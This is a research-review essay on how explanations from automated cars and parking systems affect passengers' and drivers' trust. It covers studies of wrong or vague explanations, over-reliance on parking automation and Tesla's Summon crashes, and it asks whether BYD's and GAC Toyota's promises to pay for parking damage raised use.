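A car can avoid some wrong explanations by giving less detail. "Vehicle ahead" is true whether the vehicle is a car, a van or a bus. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested whether passengers feel safer with vague wording that hides such mistakes. Thirty-nine people in virtual-reality headsets each took three simulated rides of about four to five and a half minutes.

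On one ride, the explanations were vague, such as "stopping because of the traffic sign", without mentioning that the sign was a red light. On the other two, they were detailed, but 1 of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other. The mistakes included calling a pedestrian a cyclist and reporting that a green traffic light was switched off. These mistakes never affected the driving, which was safe on every ride.

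| Average result | Vague | Detailed, about 5% wrong | Detailed, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses to signal unease or confusion | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

People felt about equally safe with vague explanations and with detailed ones that were nearly all correct. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations lowered feelings of safety, but the difference was only 0.04 points and not significant. Frequent mistakes in the explanations made people significantly more anxious than they were on either of the other rides, and 25 of the 39 participants commented that the explanations were implausible.

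Omeiza and colleagues call this a transparency paradox, because greater openness can make people more anxious. It looks less paradoxical if the aim is calibrated trust. People ought to worry about a car that misidentifies half of what it describes, and vague wording would keep them calm by hiding the problem. One participant preferred the general terms because "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings", but those terms revealed very little about how good that understanding was.

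The effect of a wrong explanation also depends on whether the listener is a passenger or is supposed to supervise the car. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but kept checking the vehicle's decisions because so many explanations were wrong. That spoils the ride for a passenger, but a supervising driver should be checking anyway, so a mistake that prompts them to look around may do some good.

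The experiment had no ride without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the explanations were better than none. It measured perceived safety and anxiety but didn't include a trust questionnaire, although six participants expressed distrust in their comments after the ride with frequent mistakes.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

People in these experiments could compare an explanation with what they saw, but they couldn't check whether it gave the real cause. Suppose a parking car stops as a pedestrian walks behind it, and a voice announces "Stopping for pedestrian". The driver sees the pedestrian and finds the explanation convincing. But the car stopped because its sensors detected a rubbish bin, and without the bin it would have kept reversing.

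This explanation is plausible, meaning it makes sense to the listener and fits what they see, but it is not faithful, because it doesn't give the factor that made the car stop. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment could not have told it from a correct explanation.

A plausible explanation that gives the wrong cause can do more harm than an obvious mistake. Suppose a car stops for a bin while a pedestrian is nearby. The message "Stopping for cyclist" would make the driver wonder what the car had detected. "Stopping for pedestrian" would suggest that the car recognises people and brakes for them, so the driver may rely on it to do so the next time, when there is no bin. The explanation would increase trust without making the car safer.

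Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful by replaying the recorded sensor data with one object removed. If the car still stops without the pedestrian but keeps going without the bin, the bin was necessary for the stop and the pedestrian was not. Drivers can't run such a test, and asking them in a questionnaire whether an explanation makes sense only measures whether they find it plausible.

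Omeiza and colleagues' experiment shows how an explanation can differ from the actual cause of a car's action. Their software used a decision tree to predict the car's next action from the objects around it. If the prediction was right, the software wrote a sentence from the inputs that had most influenced it. If the prediction was wrong, the software used the simulator's record of the scene and fixed rules instead. The researchers then edited the wording and timing and added the mistakes.

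This was a reasonable way to prepare an experiment because it let the researchers control what people heard. But even when the model predicted an action correctly, its explanation did not necessarily match the driving software's reason for that action. Two programs can both stop a car at a junction, one because the light is red and the other because the car in front has stopped. Ten participants commented that the explanations on the mostly accurate ride were plausible, but they could not tell whether those explanations gave the software's actual reasons.

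### Explanations from language models

Language models make plausible explanations much easier to produce, because they can turn almost any description of a scene into a fluent reason. In *What's Happening*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to explain a simulated car's actions aloud and answer questions. A screen also showed a map, text and a bird's-eye view of the surroundings. Twenty volunteers rode first without these features and then, at least a day later, with them.

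The share of people who did not trust self-driving cars, which the researchers defined as a score of three or less out of five, fell from 47.4% to 14.2%. The size of this drop is uncertain because Luo and colleagues report valid data from 19 people, but the percentages after the second session match a sample of 14. If the other five still distrusted the cars, the share would have been about 37%.

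Participants all received the explanations on their second visit, so some of the increase in trust could have come from practice. The voice and the screen were also introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much the language model contributed.

Luo and colleagues gave the model a sensible rule for when to speak. It was silent while the car drove steadily, announced the action before an ordinary turn, and both announced and explained a sudden action, such as stopping for a pedestrian. The rule would reduce unnecessary talk, but the researchers didn't compare it with any other.

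Conversation can also help people understand what a car does. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) had 17 people watch driving videos and question the car through a chat window. The participants asked more than 300 questions, about three for each 30-second clip. Some asked what the car could do in general, while others challenged its decisions after a crash or near miss.

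In a second study with 83 people, Molaei and colleagues compared watching the videos alone with watching them and getting a fixed written explanation, answers to people's own questions, or both. People who got both understood the car's decisions better than those who only watched or only got answers. Answers alone may have been less useful because people don't always know what to ask. The study mainly measured understanding and can't show whether trust also rose. Körber, Prasch and Bengler's result is a reason not to assume it did.

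The explanations of Molaei and colleagues' videos are also an extreme example of plausible explanations that could not be faithful. The researchers told participants that the footage came from a self-driving car, but people had driven the cars. In the first study, a researcher posing as the car typed the answers from written descriptions of what had happened. This is a good way to discover what passengers want to know, but it also shows that people can question a car at length about decisions that a human driver made.

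One possible way to check a language model's explanations is to ask it follow-up questions. In *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked a model to explain four driving scenes, then asked about causes and what would have happened if something had been different. Contradictory answers would suggest that at least one explanation was wrong, but consistent answers are weaker evidence because a model can repeat the same mistaken explanation. The model in this study had only watched the footage and hadn't controlled the car, so it had no decisions of its own to explain.

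Most explanation methods are still designed for developers rather than passengers, according to *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), which aims to link a passenger's voice commands, the software that controls the car and the explanations. This could make explanations more faithful if they are based on the information the software actually used. A model that receives only the camera images and the car's movements can only guess why the software made a decision.

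### Explaining a manoeuvre of under a minute

Parking suits advance explanations in one respect, because the car plans most of its moves before making them. In Koo and colleagues' experiment, the obstacle appeared suddenly, leaving the voice about a second to warn the driver. A parking car can plan well in advance to stop, change gear and move forwards.

Du and colleagues' seven-second warning would probably be too long for parking. In a 30-second manoeuvre with four moves, each move lasts about seven and a half seconds. The car would have to announce the next move almost as soon as the current one began, and a driver might think "Moving forward" described the current move. A warning a second or two before each change of direction seems more practical, though none of these experiments tested one.

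Describing the car's actions may also be more useful in parking than it was in Koo and colleagues' experiment. "Car is braking" adds little because drivers can already feel the braking. In parking, a message such as "One more move" would give drivers information they can't feel, even without a reason for the move.

Explanations are more useful when the car does something unexpected, such as stopping halfway into the space. If it stops for a pedestrian who has just appeared, it has little time to explain beforehand. Du and colleagues' evidence suggests that an explanation given so late might do little for trust, but it would still be worth giving if it kept the driver from taking over and reversing towards the pedestrian.

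The messages would have to be short, since passengers complained that Valeo's parking assistant, Park4U Mate, talked too much. A chat is unsuitable while the car is moving, because a driver thinking of a question or listening to a long answer may miss a cyclist. Questions could wait until the car is parked.

Vague wording may be more honest in parking than it was in Omeiza and colleagues' experiment, where it replaced details that the car had tried to identify. A car that parks with ultrasound alone can't tell a person from a post, so "Object behind, left" is the most it can accurately report. Calling the object a pedestrian would suggest that the car can recognize people, and the driver might then rely on it to watch for them.

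For the same reason, the explanation should come from the software's record of what triggered the action. A Tesla may display "Take Over Immediately" because a camera is dirty, but a language model given only the camera image might attribute the alert to a passing cyclist. The driver would believe this and never clean the camera. A short sentence that the software selected based on the actual trigger would be less fluent but more useful. It would also tell the driver what to do next, which they couldn't learn from knowing the system's limits beforehand.

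Even a correct, faithful and well-timed explanation could make a driver who is already looking around less likely to notice a hazard the car has missed. "Object behind" draws the driver's attention to the rear, perhaps just as the car's nose swings towards an undetected person at the front of the space. After a few manoeuvres in which the car has announced every obstacle, the driver may also take silence to mean that the way is clear.

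## When do drivers come to trust parking automation too much?

Drivers trust parking automation too much when they assume that no warning from the car means the way is clear, and so stop watching for people, which they are still responsible for doing. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, but researchers have recorded where drivers look while a car parks, and the American regulator has investigated crashes in which owners were supervising a car by phone.

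### Eyes on the dashboard

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, worked with MIT's AgeLab to study where drivers look while parking. Thirty-one volunteers parallel parked a 2010 Lincoln MKS between two inflatable dummy cars, with and without Ford's Active Park Assist, which automates only the steering. The parking sensors and rear-view camera worked in both cases. Kidd, Reimer and colleagues (2018) report in *Changes in driver glance behavior when using a system that automates steering* that drivers using the system spent less time looking at the parking space and more time looking at the instrument cluster, where the system displayed its messages.

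The researchers had expected some of this while the car was steering, but they were surprised that the change was even greater during the approach, when the driver was still in full control. The table shows the figures for the approach from IIHS's *Stay within the lines* (2017). The last row is the remainder, which presumably includes the parking space.

| Share of time looking at | With the system | Without it |
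|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | 46% | 3% |
| Road ahead | 31% | 44% |
| Road behind | 9% | 17% |
| Anything else | 14% | 36% |

At 10 mph, a car covers about 45 m in a ten-second approach. A driver who divided their time this way would look at the dashboard for about 20 m of that.

The volunteers had little need to look at the display, because the car sounds a chime when it finds a long enough space. They had received detailed instructions and practised, so they probably knew about the chime. Perhaps they kept checking because they couldn't tell whether the car was still searching or had missed a space. If so, a quiet tone during the search might do more to keep their eyes on the road than another message on the display.

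Looking away during the approach is distraction rather than over-reliance, because the car was only measuring gaps and drivers had no reason to expect it to brake for them. It is harder to judge whether drivers rely on the system too much when they look at the space less during the manoeuvre itself. They have less need to look at it because they don't have to aim the car, and they have to follow the system's instructions about when to move forwards or back. But somebody can still walk into the space, and a driver who looks at it less is less likely to notice.

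Reimer and Mehler, who worked on this study, had earlier found that drivers' heart rates were lower when they used Active Park Assist. In this study, drivers looked around less with the system, even though being calmer may have freed some of their attention. IIHS doesn't know how this affects crash risk, and notes that the volunteers were novices who might behave differently after long use.

In the Air Force Academy's experiments, drivers looked at a Tesla's centre display less as the session went on, so the display may well draw less attention with practice. But simpler parking aids seem to change drivers' habits for longer. In *Differences in glance behavior between drivers using a rearview camera* (Kidd and McCartt, 2016), drivers who had used a camera, parking sensors or both for an extended period looked over their shoulders significantly less than drivers with neither aid, and those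 with cameras also used their mirrors less.

Drivers can sensibly check a camera image instead of glancing over their shoulder, because the camera may show a small child who can't be seen through the rear window. A message about changing gear doesn't show any hazards. Some researchers recommend richer parking displays, which show hazards but also take the driver's eyes off the surroundings.

### Crashes under remote supervision

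Tesla's Actually Smart Summon lets a person use a phone to call the car across a car park or private property. It is a Level 2 system, so that person has to watch for hazards and stop the car when necessary. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) summarises the regulator's investigation of the feature, which ran from January 2025 to 3 April 2026 and covered about 2.6 million cars. The investigation found 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, with no injuries. Owners had used the feature millions of times, and a fraction of 1% of sessions led to an incident.

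The cars mostly hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards, typically early in a session. The app often didn't give users a complete view around the car, so they couldn't tell, for example, that it was about to reverse into something close behind.

In two of the crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras and Summon failed to detect the blockage. The app's video showed the blocked camera, but neither user stopped the car before it hit a parked one. In another incident, a car did not yield to a gate arm across a garage exit, and the user did not stop it.

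The snow crashes look like over-reliance. Someone who saw the blocked picture and let the car continue may have assumed that it had other ways of seeing, or that it would not move without them. But the user may have been watching the car instead of the phone, or may have reacted too late. NHTSA did not measure trust or attention, so we can't tell from its file which explanation is right. Over-reliance fits many of the other incidents less well, since a person who can't see a bollard hasn't chosen to rely on the car to avoid it. But moving a car by phone without first checking its surroundings may itself be a sign of too much trust.

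The low rate of incidents doesn't show that users supervised well either. A crash happens only if the car makes a mistake and nobody stops it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that owners ran 2 million sessions and the car needed help in 2,000 of them. With 97 crashes, users would have prevented about 95% of the possible crashes. If the car needed help in only 200 sessions, they would have prevented only about half. Counting unreported scrapes would lower both percentages.

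An owner who relaxed on a dry day may have trusted the car about as much as its performance justified. Being just as relaxed with snow on the cameras showed a lack of what Lee and See call specificity, which means matching trust to the circumstances.

Tesla sent owners six software updates during the investigation, mainly to improve the detection of blocked cameras and the response to moving gates. NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, but said it had not ruled out a defect. After the updates, some of what owners had learned was out of date. An owner who knew that Summon might not notice snow on its cameras could now be too cautious, while one who has read about the fix may expect it to work every time.

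### Explaining away a mistake

An explanation can lead people to trust a machine more than its performance justifies. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma judged whether slides of countryside showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first the students considered the aid reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. Those who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when its performance didn't justify it.

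One likely cause of too much trust is that explaining an error makes it seem like an exception. A driver whose car backs into a thin post may conclude that its sensors are poor. If somebody then explains that thin posts return weak echoes, the driver may decide that the sensors are good and the collision was bad luck, even though the car is just as likely to hit the next thin post.

The extra trust is justified or not depending on what the driver can do with the explanation for a failure. Knowing about weak echoes helps a driver pick out the manoeuvres that need closer watching. Hearing that "interference can occasionally confuse the sensors" may be just as reassuring, but it doesn't help the driver do this because interference is invisible.

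In Khastgir and colleagues' simulator study, people who learned a weak system's limits came to trust it more than its abilities seemed to justify, but they also had fewer accidents.

Dzindolet and colleagues' result may not apply fully to parking, because their students trusted the aid at the start, while most drivers in AAA's survey distrusted self-parking cars. An explanation that restores trust helps a driver who refuses to use a good system after one scrape, but it is harmful if the scrape was typical of how the car parks.

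Cars that can hold a conversation may make overtrust worse. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* warns that a successful conversation after a driving failure could restore people's acceptance before the car drives any better. It recommends judging such conversations by both people's immediate reaction and what they later let the car do.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

Drivers can also understand that they have to supervise a car and still fail to do it. In 2022, researchers at Delft University of Technology interviewed 103 Tesla users about Autopilot, which is mainly for motorways, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, an unfinished version that also drove in cities. The interviews were not about parking. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, report that 79% correctly answered that Autopilot does not make driving autonomous, and 90% knew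 that it requires hands on the wheel. But they conclude that understanding the system correctly did not prevent complacency and misuse.

One user felt safe enough to look away from the road for a couple of minutes. Another had written an entire email while driving a Model X but could not do so in a Model 3, because its cabin camera monitored the driver. This user presumably knew the same things about Autopilot in both cars, so the camera accounts for the difference in behavior.

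The interviews also suggest that a system's mistakes keep drivers alert. Of those interviewed, 93% trusted Autopilot and none distrusted it, whereas 42% trusted FSD Beta and 36% did not. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, found 22 people who described relying too much on Autopilot and none who said this of FSD Beta, although most had access to both. FSD Beta needed constant supervision, which users found stressful. Tesla's email warning to testers that FSD Beta might do the wrong thing at the worst time may also have kept them alert.

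This evidence is limited because the researchers recruited mainly through social media and Tesla forums, and 91% of the participants were men. The 22 people happened to bring up over-reliance, so the true number could be higher. The questions about knowledge were also very general. A driver can know that Autopilot needs supervision without knowing which objects it misses, and 75% agreed that it had no safety issues. The interviews therefore show that knowing Autopilot needs supervision is not enough to prevent over-reliance, but they provide less evidence about the effect of knowing its limits in detail.

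Better knowledge could prevent only some of the misuse. Nordhoff and colleagues distinguish knowing violations, such as hanging a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand, from behaviour that reflects misunderstanding or inexperience, such as using Autopilot on unsuitable roads. A tutorial might correct the misunderstanding, but drivers who attach a weight already know they are supposed to keep their hands on the wheel.

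Other studies found that people watch a machine less as it keeps working. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, ten drivers used Volvo's Pilot Assist, which helps with steering and speed. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. In Nkusi and colleagues' simulator study, drivers reacted late after several drives without a failure.

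Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, had 110 people imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week holiday. Each day they chose between an enjoyable safari and a dull trip to check on the robot. As the robot kept working, their trust rose and they checked less. In the fourth week the robot failed three days in a row, and the cat died if they had gone on safari on all three. Seeing a demonstration or reading other people's reports had little or only a temporary effect compared with their own experience.

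Owners of self-parking cars could be misled in the same way, because they may go months without meeting a rare failure. But they have less reason than a motorway driver or the cat's owner to stop watching, since the manoeuvre is short and looking around takes almost no effort. Over-reliance may therefore develop more slowly in parking, though none of these studies tested that.

### Measuring more than acceptance

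If owners use automated parking more and give it higher trust ratings after an explanation, they may have become better at supervising it, or they may just accept it more. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with advice from AI. They argue that neither trust ratings nor how often people agree with the advice shows whether reliance is appropriate, because appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

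In most of the reviewed studies, people gave their own judgement before seeing the machine's. This separates people who follow the machine from people who would have reached the same answer alone. In a parking experiment, researchers could show drivers the surroundings and ask whether the path is clear, then show them the car's assessment and ask again. The informative cases are those where the driver's first answer differs from the car's assessment. The table gives invented results for two drivers who each had 20 such cases, with the car right in half of them.

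| | Driver P | Driver Q |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the car when it is right (out of 10) | 9 | 8 |
| Keeps own view when the car is wrong (out of 10) | 3 | 8 |
| Follows the car in total (out of 20) | 16 | 10 |
| Reaches the right answer (out of 20) | 12 | 16 |

Driver Q relies on the car's assessments more appropriately than Driver P, who accepts them more often. Counting how often each driver accepts them would favour P, much as counting interventions can make a driver who relies on the car too much seem to trust it the right amount.

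An experiment also needs a moving car that sometimes fails, because drivers' answers to questions may not match how they brake. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automation silently steered towards a collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial, and the participants had to intervene. This tests whether drivers act when they need to. A parking version would also need many manoeuvres that go well, because otherwise a driver who brakes every time would get a perfect score.

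According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is appropriate when a system's trustworthiness causes it. A study of explanations therefore also has to vary the car's quality, as Khastgir and colleagues did. In parking, one group could use software that detects posts well and another could use software that often misses them. An explanation would improve drivers' reliance if it made only the first group brake less beside posts. If both groups braked less, it would increase acceptance regardless of how well the software worked.

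Eye tracking would help explain why drivers sometimes don't intervene when the automation fails. One driver may see a post and expect the car to stop, while another may never look. Both rely on the car too much, but the first needs to learn what the sensors miss and the second needs to watch the surroundings. Eye tracking is practical here, since De Visser and colleagues' study of parking already recorded gaze together with interventions, trust and parking success.

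Researchers should also ask about trust in particular situations, as Walker and colleagues did. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people judged an AI system's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. Telling them about the system's limitations reliably affected how closely their trust ratings for individual images matched its performance, but their overall trust ratings showed no such effect.

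Staged failures have to be rare, or drivers will learn to expect them. If each driver meets only one, a study needs about 40 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a large improvement, such as the share who fail to intervene falling from 50% to 20%. The experiments on teaching drivers about assistance systems often had 12 to 30 people per group.

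## Can a promise to pay for damage raise use without better understanding?

On 9 July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to pay for the damage when its automated parking goes wrong. The promise covers every car in China with God's Eye, BYD's package of driver assistance features. Unlike lessons and explanations, which are meant to change what drivers know about a parking system, the promise benefits owners even if they learn nothing about it.

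If a BYD car hits something while parking itself, the owner contacts BYD's after-sales staff instead of an insurer, so the next year's premium doesn't rise. Insurance-Canada.ca's *China's BYD takes on liability for its new Level-4 autonomous parking system* (2025) reports that BYD pays for repairs, damage to other people's property and injuries, provided a malfunction or software error caused the accident. BYD set no upper limit on these payments and included second-hand owners, according to Deep News' *BYD's Intelligent Parking Accident Probability Less Than One in a Million* (2025).

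In 2025 BYD also called its parking "equivalent to level four" and said drivers could take their hands, eyes and minds off the task under certain conditions, Reuters reported. That description is misleading, because an offer to pay for accidents doesn't change who has to watch for hazards. In May 2026 Yang Dongsheng, BYD's head of new automotive technology, said the company's cars had Level 2 assistance, according to EVMagz. An owner who took the 2025 statement literally would stop watching a car that still needed supervision.

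### Why liability might matter more than knowledge

An owner might think the car will scrape something once in 200 manoeuvres, at a cost of 2,600 yuan (about $360) per scrape. The expected cost is then 13 yuan per manoeuvre. If the owner values not having to park by hand at only 5 yuan, they will park by hand.

An explanation could persuade the owner that the car scrapes something only once in 2,000 manoeuvres, which would cut the expected cost to 1.3 yuan. A promise to pay for damage could cut it to 2 yuan without changing the owner's estimate of how often the car scrapes something, if the only remaining cost of a scrape is a wasted afternoon worth 400 yuan. Either way the owner starts using automated parking, but only the explanation improves their opinion of the car. In Lee and See's definition, trust concerns situations where a person could be harmed, so reducing the harm reduces how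 much trust the owner needs to use the car.

Figures from GAC Toyota, a joint venture that made a similar promise for its Bozhi electric cars in August 2025, suggest that the money at stake is usually small. *广汽丰田累计赔付485起，电池起火却0赔付，电池衰减仅11例？* (安静文艺范儿, 2026) reports that by late November 2026, owners had used automated parking 10.64 million times and had 485 accidents. The company paid out 1.2759 million yuan in total, according to *广汽丰田广州车展晒铂智7慢功夫 智能泊车赔付485起127.59万* (奇闻风向标, 2026). That is about one accident per 22,000 uses, and 0.12 yuan per use. The true accident rate is probably higher, because the 485 include only accidents the company paid for, and some owners won't have reported a light scrape.

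At that rate, the promise would cover about 88 yuan ($12) of damage a year for somebody who used the feature twice a day. Few people would change how they park for $12. If such a promise does greatly increase use, owners must either have expected many more accidents than happen or have feared a rare large bill. Large bills do occur. 杨 (2026) reports in *最高赔6万！广汽丰田晒485起赔付，还有11例主动追赔* that GAC Toyota's biggest payout was 60,679 yuan, for a new battery pack after a car misidentified a space and damaged its underside.

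A promise to pay can also change how likely owners think damage is. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, argues in 孟's (2026) newspaper report *智驾兜底政策* that a carmaker signals great confidence in its system by putting up its own money. The argument is sound within limits. If GAC Toyota's cars had scraped something once in 200 uses, the same promise would have cost it about 140 million yuan. An owner can reasonably infer that a company making this offer has cars that rarely hit things, even without knowing how ultrasonic sensors work.

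But the owner can't infer from a promise to pay which manoeuvres will fail. One of GAC Toyota's customers backed into a space with a fire-hydrant pipe above it, and the pipe shattered the car's glass roof. The company paid 42,832 yuan. A driver who knew that automated parking systems can miss overhanging objects might have seen the pipe and braked.

### BYD's usage figures

BYD has published at least three figures for the use of its automated parking, and they don't agree.

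| When BYD gave the figure | Use before the promise | Use after it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2025 | 30–40% | Over 60% |
| 21 May 2026 | Not given | 86% |
| 28 May 2026 | 21% | 93% |

KrASIA reports that Yang gave journalists the first set less than three weeks after the promise and credited the promise with "a clear rise in driver confidence". China Daily's *BYD offers to cover losses from assisted-driving accidents* (2026) gives the last set, which comes from a launch event, along with the statement that accident rates stayed close to zero.

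The starting points conflict, since use just before the promise can't have been both 21% and at least 30% on the same measure. The 21% may date from earlier in 2025, soon after BYD began putting the system in most of its range. If so, use was already rising before the promise. The end points, 86% and 93%, are only a week apart. With about 3 million cars on the road, a rise that fast is hard to believe, so BYD probably measured two different things.

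The meaning of these percentages depends heavily on what they count. EVMagz describes the 86% as usage "among users", while McDee (2026), in *BYD claims assisted driving slashes accident rates by over 80%*, describes it as the share of parking attempts. If 100 owners each park 60 times a month, and 93 of them let the car park itself once that month, then 93% of owners used the feature, but it handled only 1.6% of the parking. The percentage of owners who have ever tried the feature also cannot fall within the same group, even if most of them gave up after one attempt.

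### What else changed

BYD announced a large software update on the same day as the promise. According to 阿思達克's *比亞迪(01211.HK)推媲美L4級智能泊車 承諾在中國市場為安全兜底*, the update added a choice of three parking speeds, nose-first parking, off-centre parking and automatic mirror folding in narrow spaces, and improved the detection of overhanging obstacles. Owners who had found the system slow, or unable to use the spaces near their homes, therefore had a new reason to try it, regardless of who paid for any damage.

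The group of owners also changed. BYD had just over 1 million cars with God's Eye in July 2025, and BYD (2026) reported more than 3.15 million cars with driving assistance the following May. If the two counts cover the same systems, about two-thirds of the later owners bought their cars after the promise, and some may have chosen BYD because they wanted the car to park itself. But if the 93% is a share of owners, new buyers alone can't explain it. Even if all of them used the feature, at least 78% of the original million must have used it too.

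Those original owners also had ten more months to get used to their cars. In the Air Force Academy's experiments, drivers intervened much less after a few manoeuvres, even though nobody had promised to pay for damage. The publicity could also have raised use by reminding owners that they had the feature. Many of the American owners J.D. Power surveyed had never tried theirs.

BYD may have the data to separate some of these causes. Deep News reports that some staff wanted to limit the promise to cars with the new software, but the chairman, Wang Chuanfu, extended it to all existing cars after seeing an estimated accident probability of less than one in a million. Some owners therefore presumably got the promise before they got the update. A jump in their use during that interval couldn't have come from better parking, though it could have come from the publicity.

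A proper experiment would randomly assign owners to four groups and send them all the same reminder about the feature. The table gives invented results for the share of all parking manoeuvres that the car performs.

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| No promise to pay | 30% | 48% |
| Promise to pay | 38% | 60% |

In this example, a company that introduced both changes together would see use double from 30% to 60% and might credit the promise. But the promise adds only 8 percentage points with the old software and 12 with the new, while the update alone adds 18. BYD couldn't easily have refused some customers cover permanently, but it could have delayed cover by a month for a random half.

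The closest thing to a quick test came in May 2026, when BYD extended the promise to city driving for one year. *比亚迪全球首创智驾双兜底 真敢赔!* (汽车显微镜, 2026) reports that daily users rose by 50% within three days. Practice and new buyers could have made little difference in that time, so this is better evidence that the promise, or the publicity around it, affects behaviour. But existing owners had to install a new version of the software to get the cover, so the update could again explain the rise. The rise could also have faded by the following week.

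### Who pays and who is responsible

According to 42HOW's *How Does BYD's New OTA Upgrade Transform Smart Parking?*, most brands' parking systems are Level 2, and their users have to accept responsibility for accidents or buy extra insurance. Some Chinese carmakers offer such insurance jointly with an insurer. It usually has a payout limit and may not cover the later rise in premiums, according to Internet Info Agency's *Automakers Diverge on Liability Models Amid Rise of ADAS* (2026). These owners therefore still have a financial reason to prevent scrapes.

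BYD promises to pay for the damage, but the driver probably remains legally responsible. Insurance-Canada.ca concludes that the driver is "not responsible any longer", which overstates the promise's effect. 孟 reports that the police held drivers fully responsible in several recent Chinese accidents involving driving assistance, because the law treats these features only as aids. Money also can't undo an injury to a pedestrian, and watching for pedestrians is the task the driver most needs to keep doing.

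A promise to pay for damage could weaken the driver's reason to intervene, because letting the car carry on would no longer risk a repair bill. It could therefore turn an overcautious driver, like Driver A in the earlier example, into an over-reliant one, like Driver C. A similar promise from Tesla would not have made Summon any better at detecting the gates and bollards it hit.

The terms of the guarantee can even discourage a driver from stepping in. 孟 quotes a social media user who worried that taking over from a failing system might void the guarantee, while not doing so might cause a crash. The user was discussing driving assistance in general, but a driver using automated parking could face the same dilemma. In some cars, turning the steering wheel cancels the manoeuvre, so a driver who grabs the wheel just before hitting a wall might have to prove that the car had been parking itself.

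GAC Toyota is already in a dispute of this kind. An owner said her car was parking itself when it backed into a wall in September 2026, and that security footage at the police station showed nobody steering. The dealer told her that the manufacturer's data showed the feature was never switched on, but refused to release the data, citing confidentiality, according to 张 (2026), in *说好的兜底呢？”广汽丰田被质疑“泊车兜底”不兑现，还减配智驾*. It is unclear who is right. Another owner whose claim was refused said they would never dare use automated parking again. A promise can evidently reduce use if owners come to think the company won't keep it.

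Besides compensation, the owners 孟 interviewed wanted carmakers to tell them plainly what a system can and can't do, and to give them the complete data after an accident.

### Parking without a supervisor in Stuttgart

At Stuttgart Airport, Bosch and Mercedes-Benz also removed the driver's duty to supervise. Their Level 4 system drives the car to a space the user has booked and later drives it back out. Reuters' *Bosch, Mercedes-Benz to roll out fully-automated parking at Stuttgart Airport* (2022) reports that the system relies on sensors installed in the garage to detect obstacles in the car's path. Germany's approval covered only one building, partly because of this reliance, but BYD's promise applies throughout China, in car parks without such equipment.

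A user in Stuttgart has much less need to understand the system's limits. Knowing that sensors can miss a thin post wouldn't help them, because they have walked away and can't brake. They need to know only which cars and which garage the approval covers. They also decide whether to trust the system only once, when they leave the car, so researchers couldn't measure that trust by counting how often they intervene.

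In November 2022 Bosch described the service as "coming soon". It is unclear whether the service is running in late 2026 or how many people have used it. The Engineer's *Automated valet parking approved at Stuttgart Airport* reported that Bosch aimed to equip more garages. The approval shows that a regulator accepted the design, but neither the approval nor Bosch's plan is evidence that drivers trust the service.

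### Trust, lower stakes or better parking

快科技's *比亚迪解释什么才是真兜底* (2026) reports that BYD's Wang Chuanfu explained low use of driving assistance by saying that people "dare not use" it because they have no confidence in the technology. The usage figures fit that explanation, but they fit equally well if owners still expect the car to scrape something and no longer mind, take the promise as a sign that the car is good, or simply like the new mirror-folding.

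Asking owners how often they expect the car to hit something would help distinguish the two explanations. If the promise only lowered the stakes, their estimates would stay the same, and use would fall again if BYD withdrew the cover. If it increased trust, their estimates would fall, including for manoeuvres with the old software.

Until somebody does this, the most plausible explanation is that better software and lower stakes both raised use, and that some owners also came to trust the car more because BYD was willing to pay. The increase is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The figures give no evidence that owners learned where the system fails, so explaining its limits is probably not the only way to get people to use automated parking. Drivers may still need that explanation to supervise the system well.
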